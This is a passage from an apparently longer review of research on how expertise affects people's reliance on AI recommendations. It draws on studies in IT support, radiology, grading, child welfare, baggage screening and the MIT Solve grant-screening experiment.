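The threshold rule also requires an estimate of *k*, the AI's accuracy, and domain expertise may not help a screener make that estimate. Knowledge of AI might therefore change how much a screener relies on the AI, independently of domain expertise.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn examined how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it in a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrust. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. People with a little familiarity may have learned that these systems are impressive but not yet seen how they fail.

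A non-linear pattern like this can disappear in a study that sorts people into two groups. If complete beginners are wary, people with slight knowledge are trusting and specialists are selective, the "low knowledge" average combines the first two groups and may be close to the "high knowledge" average. The pattern can also disappear in a regression with a single interaction term.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper attributes the lower automation bias to training in decision-making and in AI. These results look more favourable to professional training than those for the national-security forecasters, but the two studies emphasise different errors. The forecasters lost accuracy by rejecting good advice, while automation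 bias means accepting bad advice, and a group can be prone to one error but not the other. People who enter a military academy also differ from the public in age and education and are selected for admission, so the comparison cannot show that training alone caused the difference.

### Ability against aversion

Allen and Choudhury try to explain why experience sometimes helps people work with an algorithm and sometimes gets in the way. Experience improves a worker's ability to judge advice and put it to use. It also increases her aversion to taking advice. If *A*(*x*) is what *x* years of experience add through ability and *V*(*x*) is what they cost through aversion, the net benefit is

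*A*(*x*) − *V*(*x*)

The net benefit rises as long as another year of experience adds more ability than aversion, and falls when it adds less. Allen and Choudhury expected it to peak at a middle level of experience, because people learn fastest early in their careers and aversion is strongest among experts. The peak would come early in a field where experience teaches little, and if aversion were weak enough, there might be no peak.

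They tested the idea at a large Indian technology company, where 154 IT support workers with up to 15 years' experience handled requests to fix technical problems, known as help tickets. The company had more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool read each ticket and listed the instructions most likely to apply. The worker chose a set and checked details such as the server address, and the tool then carried out the instructions. Its top suggestion was right about 90 per cent of the time, but nobody told the workers that.

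Each worker had four hours for eight tickets, normally four to resolve by hand and nearly identical versions of the same four to resolve with the tool, in random order, so the researchers could compare each worker's results with and without it. On average, the tool made no detectable difference to the share of tickets resolved, but its effect varied with experience. Workers in the middle of the experience range did significantly better with the tool, those with ten or more years did about the same, and those with three years or less did worse.

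Like the most experienced workers, the least experienced often ignored correct suggestions, and they did not follow the advice more. In 79 per cent of these rejections, the worker "released" the ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later. The two groups seem to have released tickets for different reasons. Inexperienced workers released the harder tickets, which took their peers nine minutes longer on average than the tickets the inexperienced workers attempted. Highly experienced workers released easy and hard tickets alike, which suggests that difficulty wasn't their reason. Among tickets that workers attempted with the tool, success rose with experience, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance in the strictest version of the analysis.

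In interviews, a worker with two years' experience explained that people like him released tickets because they did not know the problem. If the tool turned out to be wrong, they would have to repair the damage, so doing the job by hand felt safer. Low confidence therefore does not always lead to deference, since a novice who doubts her own answer can still reject the AI's if she also doubts her ability to tell whether it is right. Allen and Choudhury considered whether the novices were overconfident instead, but overconfident people should have attempted more tickets and got more of them wrong, whereas these workers held back.

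The veterans had different reasons. They believed they understood how the company's systems fitted together better than the tool, which offered only a short label. One with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook." They also felt answerable for the outcome. If the tool's fix took down an important server, a senior person would have to explain why. One interviewee thought an inexperienced colleague would never consider that.

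The authors acknowledge some weaknesses in the experiment. The company gave senior staff different tickets from junior staff, although the inverted U also appeared within the middle grade alone. The analysis of motives compares people who differ in more than experience. The tool also carried out the fixes it recommended, so a veteran who refused it may have trusted the recommendation but worried about the execution. An AI that only advises a screener carries less of that risk, so veterans' aversion could be weaker in a grant competition than it was here.

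Workers who distrusted the tool could also release a ticket, handing the problem back to a slower process with little consequence for themselves. A screener can similarly pass a doubtful application to the next round. If novices do this whenever they can't judge a recommendation to reject, they will seem to resist the AI's recommendations to reject and defer to its recommendations to pass, even if they have no general attitude towards AI.

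### Being seen to rely on AI

The veterans worried about what would happen if the advice was wrong, but a worker may also worry about how taking advice makes her look, even when it is right. Almog tested this with 450 freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for remote work. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each first answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. On their own they were right about 55 per cent of the time, and none beat the AI.

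A human-resources specialist would then score the workers, and the firm would rehire some of them at double pay. In one randomly assigned group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. In the others, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what she would see and that her instructions were to judge who would be most accurate on the same task with the same AI. Taking good advice could only help their accuracy, so workers who expected her to follow those instructions had no reason to hide that they had taken it.

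Workers still switched to the AI's answer less often when their reliance was visible (26.2 per cent of images) than when it was private (30.5 per cent). Counting only the images on which the AI disagreed with them, the rate fell from 64 per cent in private to 56 per cent when visible. Final accuracy also fell, from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent.

The visible group was no more selective than the private group about which advice to take. Almog simulated the private group randomly refusing 14 per cent of the recommendations it had accepted. In the simulation, its average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's actual gain of 20.3.

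Visibility lowers the threshold for switching to the AI's answer. A worker who expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on AI switches only when *p* is below *k* − *λ*, where *λ* is the accuracy she is willing to give up to avoid looking dependent. Overconfidence looks the same from the outside, because a worker who overrates herself also keeps answers she should abandon. An observer who sees an expert override the AI therefore can't tell whether she believes she is right or wants to look as if she does. Almog could separate the two explanations because he changed only what the specialist saw.

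When workers chose a compliment for their public profile, 12 per cent of the private group picked "confidence in your own judgment" over effort or skill. So did 26 per cent of the visible group, who expected the profile to show whether they had used the AI more than average. Their worry about the evaluator had some basis. When Almog rehired some of these workers to rate others, they penalised AI use even though their own pay depended on picking accurate partners. They penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

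The effect can occur without a financial motive. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog had 220 people do a similar task and then join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. For half of them, the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. The comparison didn't affect their earnings, and they would probably never meet the caller again, but they used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other half and were 2.7 points less accurate.

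Professional standing might make these concerns stronger. A panel values a senior reviewer for her judgment, and a log showing that she agreed with the AI on every application could lead others to ask why the panel needs her. If people who work with AI want to show confidence in their own judgment, those with a reputation for good judgment have the most to lose by appearing to lack that confidence.

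There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A student on a trial contract may worry more about the impression she makes than a reviewer with a long record does. Following the AI can also protect a screener from blame. Almog cites evidence from Albright (2024) that algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from criticism when they make a visible mistake. Similarly, a screener who rejects a future success would prefer that the AI had also recommended rejection.

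None of these studies tests whether professional standing changes the effect of being observed. The closest evidence is from the Upwork experiment, where being observed had a similar effect on workers with more and less experience and earnings on the platform. One group was told that the specialist had been assured of their strong track records, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others whose reliance was visible. Some workers said the reassurance raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. However, these were freelancers sorting images, and a good record in freelance data entry is very different from the standing of a senior scientist or investor. A direct test would recruit junior and senior reviewers, randomly vary whether colleagues can see how often each one follows the AI, and compare how much this visibility changes reliance in the two groups.

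## Recognising wrong recommendations

An expert may reject an AI's recommendation because she wants to look independent or because she has found a mistake in it. These reasons can be told apart over many applications, because a screener who wants to look independent also rejects good recommendations, while one who can spot mistakes rejects mostly bad ones. Knowing only that experts defer less is not enough to tell which reason applies.

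Suppose an AI is right on 80 per cent of applications. A novice follows 95 per cent of its right recommendations and 85 per cent of its wrong ones, while an expert follows 90 per cent and 50 per cent. The last column shows the same novice after a warning about AI has led her to reject a random 12 per cent of the recommendations she would have followed.

| | Novice | Expert | Warned novice |
|---|---|---|---|
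| Follows the AI when it is right | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 85% | 50% | 75% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 40 points | 9 points |
| Follows the AI overall | 93% | 82% | 82% |

The expert and the warned novice follow the AI equally often, so counting only overall agreement would make them look equally resistant. But the warned novice still accepts three-quarters of the wrong recommendations and is no better at telling them from right ones than before the warning. Real training can have this effect. According to a summary in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a short AI literacy session that Puppart and Aru gave students did not significantly reduce over-reliance but made the students ignore correct recommendations more often.

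High discrimination doesn't prove that a screener examined the recommendation. If she never looks at the AI's recommendations and makes the right pass-or-reject decision 70 per cent of the time, she will match the AI on 70 per cent of the applications it gets right and 30 per cent of those it gets wrong. Her discrimination is the difference, 40 points, which is the same as the expert's and comes entirely from her own knowledge of the field.

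### Planted errors in medical images

Medical images often have an established diagnosis, so researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many readers accept it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

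When the AI's suggestion was right, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated 79.7, 81.3 and 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 per cent correctly. The very experienced group accepted right suggestions as often as the others did, so a general reluctance to follow the AI can't explain why it rejected more of the wrong ones. Even so, it got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that the effect on highly experienced radiologists had surprised the team.

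With 27 radiologists, the groups were small, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings. This may have led some of them to abandon correct answers.

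In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in doing so. Each X-ray came with a proposed diagnosis, and for each participant two of the eight diagnoses, picked at random, were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

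Among the radiologists, 28 per cent rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28 per cent accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17 per cent rejected both and 42 per cent accepted both. The rest must have rejected one of the two, so the radiologists rejected about 50 per cent of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 38 per cent. Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists did 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38 per cent better. If these are percentage points, which fits the regression results, the two groups accepted about 90 and 75 per cent of the correct diagnoses.

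| Accuracy | Advice right | Advice wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | at least 0 points |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | at least 6 points |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | at least 28 points |
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | about 75% | about 38% | about 13 points |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | about 40 points |

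The mammography figures for discrimination are minimums. The calculation counts every wrong reading after a wrong suggestion as following the AI, but BI-RADS has several categories, so some readers may have chosen a different wrong one. This problem does not arise in the X-ray experiment, where physicians had to agree or disagree with the proposed diagnosis. However, a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as accurate even if her own alternative was also wrong.

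The radiologists agreed with the advice more often than the other physicians did, on about 80 per cent of cases against 72, apparently because they recognised more of the correct diagnoses. They rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it about as often as when they thought it came from a colleague. A survey of their attitudes would therefore have suggested an aversion to AI advice that was not evident in their diagnoses.

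Neither experiment includes readings without advice for comparison. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does, as its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false alarm. Moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14 such ratings, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

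The most and least experienced readers were therefore equally good at reading these scans on their own, but only the least experienced changed their minds. Greater accuracy can't explain that difference. The most experienced readers may have seen why the AI was wrong, or they may have ignored it, and false alarms alone can't show which. Thirty readings per group is also a very small sample.

Research on skin lesions shows more clearly who benefits from good advice than who recognises bad advice. According to the commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that AI support helped the least experienced readers most. Gaube and colleagues cite the same work when they suggest that such readers may be more susceptible to inaccurate advice. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed lesions with and without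 a newer AI system. With AI, accuracy rose by 17 per cent among the least competent, 12 per cent in the middle group and 6 per cent among the most competent. But novices can improve a lot just by copying an accurate AI. In this study the AI alone was right 81 per cent of the time, and the clinicians using it were right 80 per cent of the time.

*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised the share of cancers that generalists caught from 64.6 to 92.5 per cent. Their specificity, the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared, fell by 6.3 per cent. Expert dermatologists caught only slightly more cancers with AI (86.3 per cent, up from 84.2) but kept or improved their specificity. The generalists seem to have accepted the AI's warnings readily, and most of them were worth accepting.

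A screener can judge a case correctly and still follow a wrong AI recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents in breast imaging classified each case and then recommended what to do about it. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the residents had classified the case correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI 19.4 per cent of the time. A grant screener could likewise describe an application's strengths accurately in her notes and then reject it because the AI recommended rejection.

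### Experienced professionals without an advantage

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no such benefit from experience. They analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of each of 15 findings from 0 to 100, with and without AI predictions. The study used the AI's actual errors rather than planted ones. The researchers measured how much closer each radiologist's estimates came to the true probability with the AI's help.

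The AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, but experience did not predict which. Years of practice (above or below the median of six), specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools did not predict the benefit across all findings, either alone or in combination. When the researchers used all three to sort the radiologists, errors fell by 0.09 points among those expected to gain less and by 0.07 among those expected to gain more.

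Skill did not reliably predict the benefit of AI either. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays without AI will usually do better on a second reading, whether or not the AI helps. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure her skill and her improvement, weak radiologists will seem to gain most. Yu and colleagues found this pattern when they used the same cases for both, but when they measured skill on one set and improvement on another, the relation was no longer statistically significant. Earlier studies in which weaker readers gained most may be biased in the same way if they used the same cases to sort readers and measure improvement.

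The AI's accuracy mattered much more. On average, predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced the radiologists' errors by 0.7 points, while predictions off by more than 80 points increased them by 16.8 points. Such extreme mistakes were rare, with 371 observations compared with 176,130 in the most accurate range. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

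This result conflicts with the mammography experiment less than it seems, because the average benefit combines the effects of right and wrong advice. An experienced radiologist might resist the AI's worst mistakes but also ignore some of its good predictions, while a less experienced one might accept more of both, and both could end up with almost no net gain. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for each group ran from about −0.2 to 0.4 points, so the difference between the groups could be larger than the average benefit in either. All 140 participants were radiologists, so the comparison covers only differences in experience within the profession.

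Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. This was a general reluctance to use the predictions, yet radiologists in the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. The format may explain some of the contrast. Gaube and colleagues showed physicians a finished diagnosis that they had to actively reject, which could have anchored them to it, whereas radiologists given a probability still have to form their own estimate. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent when they were not, so they risked counting the same evidence twice.

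The other important contrary result comes from teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers whose exercise deserved 8 and too lenient for those whose exercise deserved 2. The study also randomised whether teachers were told the grade came from a colleague or from an AI. A list beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

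Many teachers did not fully correct a wrong suggested grade. When the suggestion was harsh (a 5, which was 3 points below the fair grade), their final grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had suggested it and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. On average, they removed only about half of the error. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the miss by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggestion was lenient, the label made no detectable difference, and the average misses were larger, at 1.8 points with the AI label and 1.9 with the colleague label.

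The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience, which averaged about 20 years. For harsh grades, the effect was clearly present among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their technological literacy highly. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among their counterparts. These results do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology supervise AI better. They also do not establish that technological confidence makes people defer, since the confidence intervals of some of these subgroups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences.

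Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent and responsible. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated both the harsh and the lenient algorithm as less able than a colleague, and they gave these ratings only after grading the exercise.

The experiment also compares only the AI label with the colleague label, so experienced teachers could correct more of every kind of error than beginners and still show the same difference between labels. Because the answers were already marked, teachers could find the mistake without knowing the subject, as long as they were willing to count and to overrule the grade. Readers in the mammography experiment had to see what was wrong with the image, and domain expertise should help much more with that kind of error.

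The direction of the mistakes that people let through seems to depend on the setting. Yu and colleagues found that AI predictions did more harm when they overstated the probability of disease than when they understated it by as much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites evidence that Maryland judges, unlike the teachers, tended to follow sentencing recommendations for violent offenders that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly severe, although people, not AI, had made the occasional errors in these recommendations. The teachers' tolerance of harsh AI grades is a reason to examine AI rejections in hiring closely, but recruiters may not respond the same way.

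### Child-welfare calls and airport baggage

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a real screening process in which an AI tool made unplanned mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score between 1 and 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

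The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries return zero instead of a family's actual history, so the tool sometimes showed workers the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the scores afterwards, which let them compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect ones.

Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. A general reluctance to follow it does not explain the result either, because they would then have rejected correct scores just as often.

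The workers were well placed to catch these mistakes because they heard the caller's account and could look up the family records that the tool had misread. A score that counted no earlier welfare cases would look odd to a worker who could see those cases on her screen. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the research that workers used the correct information in the county's systems to make better-informed decisions.

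The research shows that professionals can recognise wrong scores, but it doesn't show that their expertise is the reason, because it has no group of novices for comparison. A careful newcomer with the same records might have done as well. Most of the errors were mild, and a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still misjudge a child's risk, and workers would have found that harder to notice.

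In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students with no experience to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Half of each group had a computerised aid that could flag a suspected weapon and mark its position. The aid was 75 per cent reliable and never missed a weapon, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or marked the wrong object. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

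The professionals followed the aid more than the students did, although Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the opposite. When the aid flagged a weapon, the professionals agreed 76 per cent of the time and the students 58 per cent. When it reported no weapon, the professionals agreed 96 per cent of the time and the students 88 per cent. The aid never missed a weapon, so its "no target" message was always right, and each time a student overruled it, the student flagged a harmless bag.

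Much of this agreement probably reflects the professionals' own skill. The reported averages imply that, without the aid, the professionals found roughly three-quarters of the weapons and the students roughly half. The professionals would therefore have agreed with more of the correct alarms even without seeing them. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the professionals used the aid to confirm decisions they had already made, while the students based their decisions on it. However, the researchers did not ask participants how they used the aid. The figures also leave out three professionals who chose to work without any support and may have been the most reluctant to use the aid.

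The students gained more from the aid despite following it less. Their ability to tell bags with weapons from harmless ones, measured on a scale called *d′* where 0 means guessing, rose from 1.15 to 1.49. The professionals' score barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.33, although the difference between the gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Even with the aid, the students performed far worse than professionals without it.

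Participants with more expertise agreed more with the advice in the baggage experiment, and apparently in the chest X-ray experiment too, whereas the national-security forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues heavily discounted the advice they received. Radiologists and baggage screeners can often confirm a correct recommendation by looking at the image, but forecasters have to wait for events to show whether a recommendation was correct.

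### Applicants and missing feedback

De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related distinction between diagnostic tasks, whose answers people could in principle know now, and prognostic tasks, which concern what will happen later. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion mostly in prognostic ones. Hiring involves both. Whether an applicant holds the required licence is diagnostic, and whether she will do the job well is prognostic.

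If an AI rejects a nurse for lacking a licence that appears on the second page of her CV, a screener can catch the mistake by looking at the source, as the call workers did. This takes time and attention more than expertise. If the AI wrongly predicts that the nurse would perform poorly, the CV may not reveal the mistake. An experienced recruiter might notice that the AI had undervalued a particular kind of training, but could also disagree because of an untested hunch. The advantage of experienced radiologists therefore carries over best to mistakes that someone who knows the job can see in the application.

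Recruiters also have fewer chances than baggage screeners to learn which of their disagreements with an AI were justified. Baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports project images of fictional threats onto the X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners frequent feedback they would otherwise lack. European rules also require at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months, according to Chavaillaz and colleagues. A recruiter with 15 years of practice may never have had a comparable test. Her experience could make her more willing to overrule the AI but no better at judging when she should.

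Recruiters get more feedback about the candidates they hire than about those they reject. If the AI recommends a poor candidate and the company hires him, his manager will eventually find out. If it rejects a good one, she takes a job elsewhere and the recruiter never learns of the mistake. A recruiter can therefore learn that the AI overrates certain applicants, but not that it wrongly rejects others. Teachers were slower to correct this second kind of error when the grade carried an AI label.

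Organisations could create some of the missing feedback by planting errors in the AI's recommendations. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a way to do this with teaching videos, which are about as open to interpretation as job applications. Twelve experts first rated the videos without help and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced 26 of the scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original, and kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video. They used 80 correct AI scores for comparison.

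A hiring study that planted errors in the AI's recommendations would test whether screeners notice mistakes that the application can reveal, but it would provide little evidence of how well they predict job performance. The study would also need to include correct recommendations, because a screener who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

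## Recommendations with and without written reasons: screening innovations and grants

Two reviewers can agree on every fact in a grant application and still disagree about whether it deserves a closer reading. An AI's verdict on that question is therefore hard to prove wrong, and researchers would learn little by planting errors in its recommendations. A language model can also write fluent reasons for whichever verdict it gives. The MIT Solve experiment tested how much those reasons add to the verdict's influence by showing some screeners the verdict alone and others the verdict with reasons.

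### The MIT Solve experiment

Lane and colleagues picked 48 submissions at random from the 531 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Between April and June 2024, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about them. The 72 experts were 20 MIT Solve staff and 52 reviewers and affiliates. The 156 non-experts were 113 undergraduate business students at the University of Washington and 43 members of the Aspire Leaders Program, a business course for low-income, first-generation college students and recent graduates from around the world. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* incorrectly describe all 228 as experienced evaluators, when more than two-thirds were non-experts.

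Each screener worked under two of the three conditions: no recommendation, a black-box recommendation or a narrative explanation. The black-box version showed "pass" or "fail" on each of MIT Solve's five criteria without giving reasons, so screeners still knew which criterion a submission had failed. The narrative version added a model-written rationale of around 200 words. Screeners in every condition could also open an AI-written summary of the submission, so even those without recommendations had access to some AI output.

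Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, including 12 minutes of training, and a timer counted down 2.5 minutes for each submission. Each person judged 10 to 30 submissions.

The recommendations came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each criterion, with one submission from the previous year that had met it and one that had not. The model wrote out its reasoning, then gave the percentage likelihood that the submission met the criterion. The researchers instructed it to pass only submissions that clearly qualified, and they set the pass mark at 75 per cent on every criterion because MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the entries. A submission rated 70 per cent likely to meet a criterion therefore failed it. Lane and colleagues call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary and warn that the percentages are not true probabilities.

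The result was a strict adviser, which passed 20 of the 48 submissions (42 per cent). Unaided screeners passed 68 per cent.

| | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Decisions matching the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Passed when the AI said pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Rejected when the AI failed it on objective criteria | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
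| Rejected when the AI failed it on subjective criteria | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

Written reasons added only two percentage points to the bare verdict's effect on overall agreement, but they had a larger effect on some rejections. MIT Solve's screeners regard two of the criteria as subjective: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. They regard the other three (a working prototype, a fit with the challenge, and the use of technology) as objective. When the AI rejected a submission on subjective grounds, reasons raised the rejection rate by a further 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.006), as the last row shows. Reasons made no detectable difference when the AI rejected on objective grounds or recommended a pass.

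A likely explanation is that a verdict on an objective criterion is informative even without written reasons. A screener who reads "fails on prototype stage" can settle the matter by checking the application's description of the prototype. If she reads only "fails on quality", she doesn't know what to look for, so a written argument can influence her more. However, the result rests on few submissions. The AI rejected 17 of the 48 on subjective grounds and 11 on objective ones, and its arguments might have been better or worse for a different set.

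The criteria labelled "objective" also leave room for judgment. For the technology criterion, for example, the AI is prompted to consider whether the solution would still work without the technology. Unaided screeners agreed with only 59 per cent of the AI's objective rejections. MIT Solve later used a version of the tool in its live competition, and staff checked it. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that the failure reasons staff most often found mistaken concerned fit with the challenge and use of technology, both "objective" criteria.

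Screeners in the experiment had to name the criterion on which they rejected a submission, and they sometimes agreed with the AI's rejection but gave a different reason. If a rejection counts as agreement only when the screener chose the same kind of criterion as the AI, the three agreement rates fall to 44, 59 and 61 per cent. When screeners agreed with an AI rejection based on an objective criterion, about half of them cited a subjective one instead.

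### Experts and non-experts

Lane and colleagues found no significant interaction with expertise in their overall test, but that test used the pass rate as its outcome, which is a poor measure of deference. If non-experts pass more of the submissions the AI favours and reject more of those it doesn't, the two changes offset each other in the pass rate, and the test can miss their extra deference completely.

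Separating the decisions by type of recommendation avoids this problem. The next table shows how many percentage points each group moved towards the AI's recommendation, compared with people in the same group who saw no recommendation. The figures come from regressions that adjust for differences between submissions.

| The AI's recommendation | Experts, verdict only | Experts, with reasons | Non-experts, verdict only | Non-experts, with reasons |
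|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7.4 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| Fail, objective criteria | 19.1 | 16.2 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| Fail, subjective criteria | 12.3 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 34.4 |

The difference between experts and non-experts was statistically significant only when the AI recommended a pass and gave reasons. The effect came from non-experts, and the experts' response was indistinguishable from zero. Experts' higher starting point doesn't account for this. Unaided, they passed roughly 83 per cent of these submissions, against 74 per cent for non-experts, but their pass rate rose by only about 3 of a possible 17 points, while non-experts' rose by 16 of a possible 26.

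Experts and non-experts did not differ significantly in how far "fail" verdicts moved them, on either kind of criterion and with or without reasons, but the estimates are imprecise. For "fail" verdicts on subjective criteria with reasons, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from non-experts moving 22 points more than experts to 6 points less.

In all six comparisons, non-experts deferred to the AI more than experts did. When the differences are weighted by how often the AI gave each kind of recommendation, non-experts moved about 7 points further than experts towards a bare verdict and about 10 points further towards one with reasons. If the estimates are treated as independent, the second figure is nearly three standard errors from zero. This calculation is rough, and the result could still reflect differences between the particular people who saw each condition. When Lane and colleagues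 adjusted for each screener's general tendency to pass or reject, the gap between experts and non-experts shrank to about one point on subjective rejections. On objective rejections it remained at 3 to 8 points, with a margin of error more than twice the size of the gap. The experiment therefore gives some support to the usual claim that novices defer more, but doesn't establish it.

When the AI rejected a submission on subjective grounds, written reasons had as much effect on experts as on non-experts, adding 14 points to the experts' movement and 11 to the non-experts'. Yaniv's account of advice predicts that reasons will sway non-experts more, because they have fewer reasons of their own. That prediction held for recommendations to pass but not for subjective rejections.

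The expert group was small and mixed, which is part of the difficulty. The trial's AEA RCT Registry entry lists a planned sample of around 400 participants, far more than took part. The experts could include MIT Solve's financial sponsors, and a sponsor might know less about health care in poor countries than a member of the Aspire programme who grew up in one. The group included only 20 staff, too few to tell whether they responded differently from the 52 outside reviewers and affiliates, and the group's average could hide opposite reactions.

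The experts' tie to the organisation could also explain why they deferred to the AI, without assuming that bad arguments persuaded them. Whether a submission is worth a reviewer's time depends on how many reviewers MIT Solve has and how selective it wants to be. Lane and colleagues note that the AI applied stricter standards than the screeners, in line with the organisation's aim of cutting the pool by half. An affiliate who read the AI's reasons for a rejection may have concluded that she had been too generous by MIT Solve's standards.

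### Three versions of the quality result

The research's conclusion about whether the written reasons led to worse decisions changed between 2024 and 2026, though the data appear to be the same in every version.

For the working paper, outside judges each rated six randomly chosen submissions on four qualities. Lane and colleagues then compared the ratings of the submissions that screeners passed with those of the submissions they rejected. A larger gap means the screeners were better at separating better submissions from worse ones.

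| Rating gap between passed and rejected submissions | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The working paper concludes that screeners who saw only the verdict outperformed both other groups. Both kinds of recommendation did widen the gap compared with no recommendation, but the results don't establish that the bare verdict worked better than the verdict with reasons. The two effects differ by at most 0.07, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. On feasibility, the screeners who saw reasons did slightly better. The regression also treats 3,002 decisions as separate observations, although they were based on only 48 sets of ratings, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

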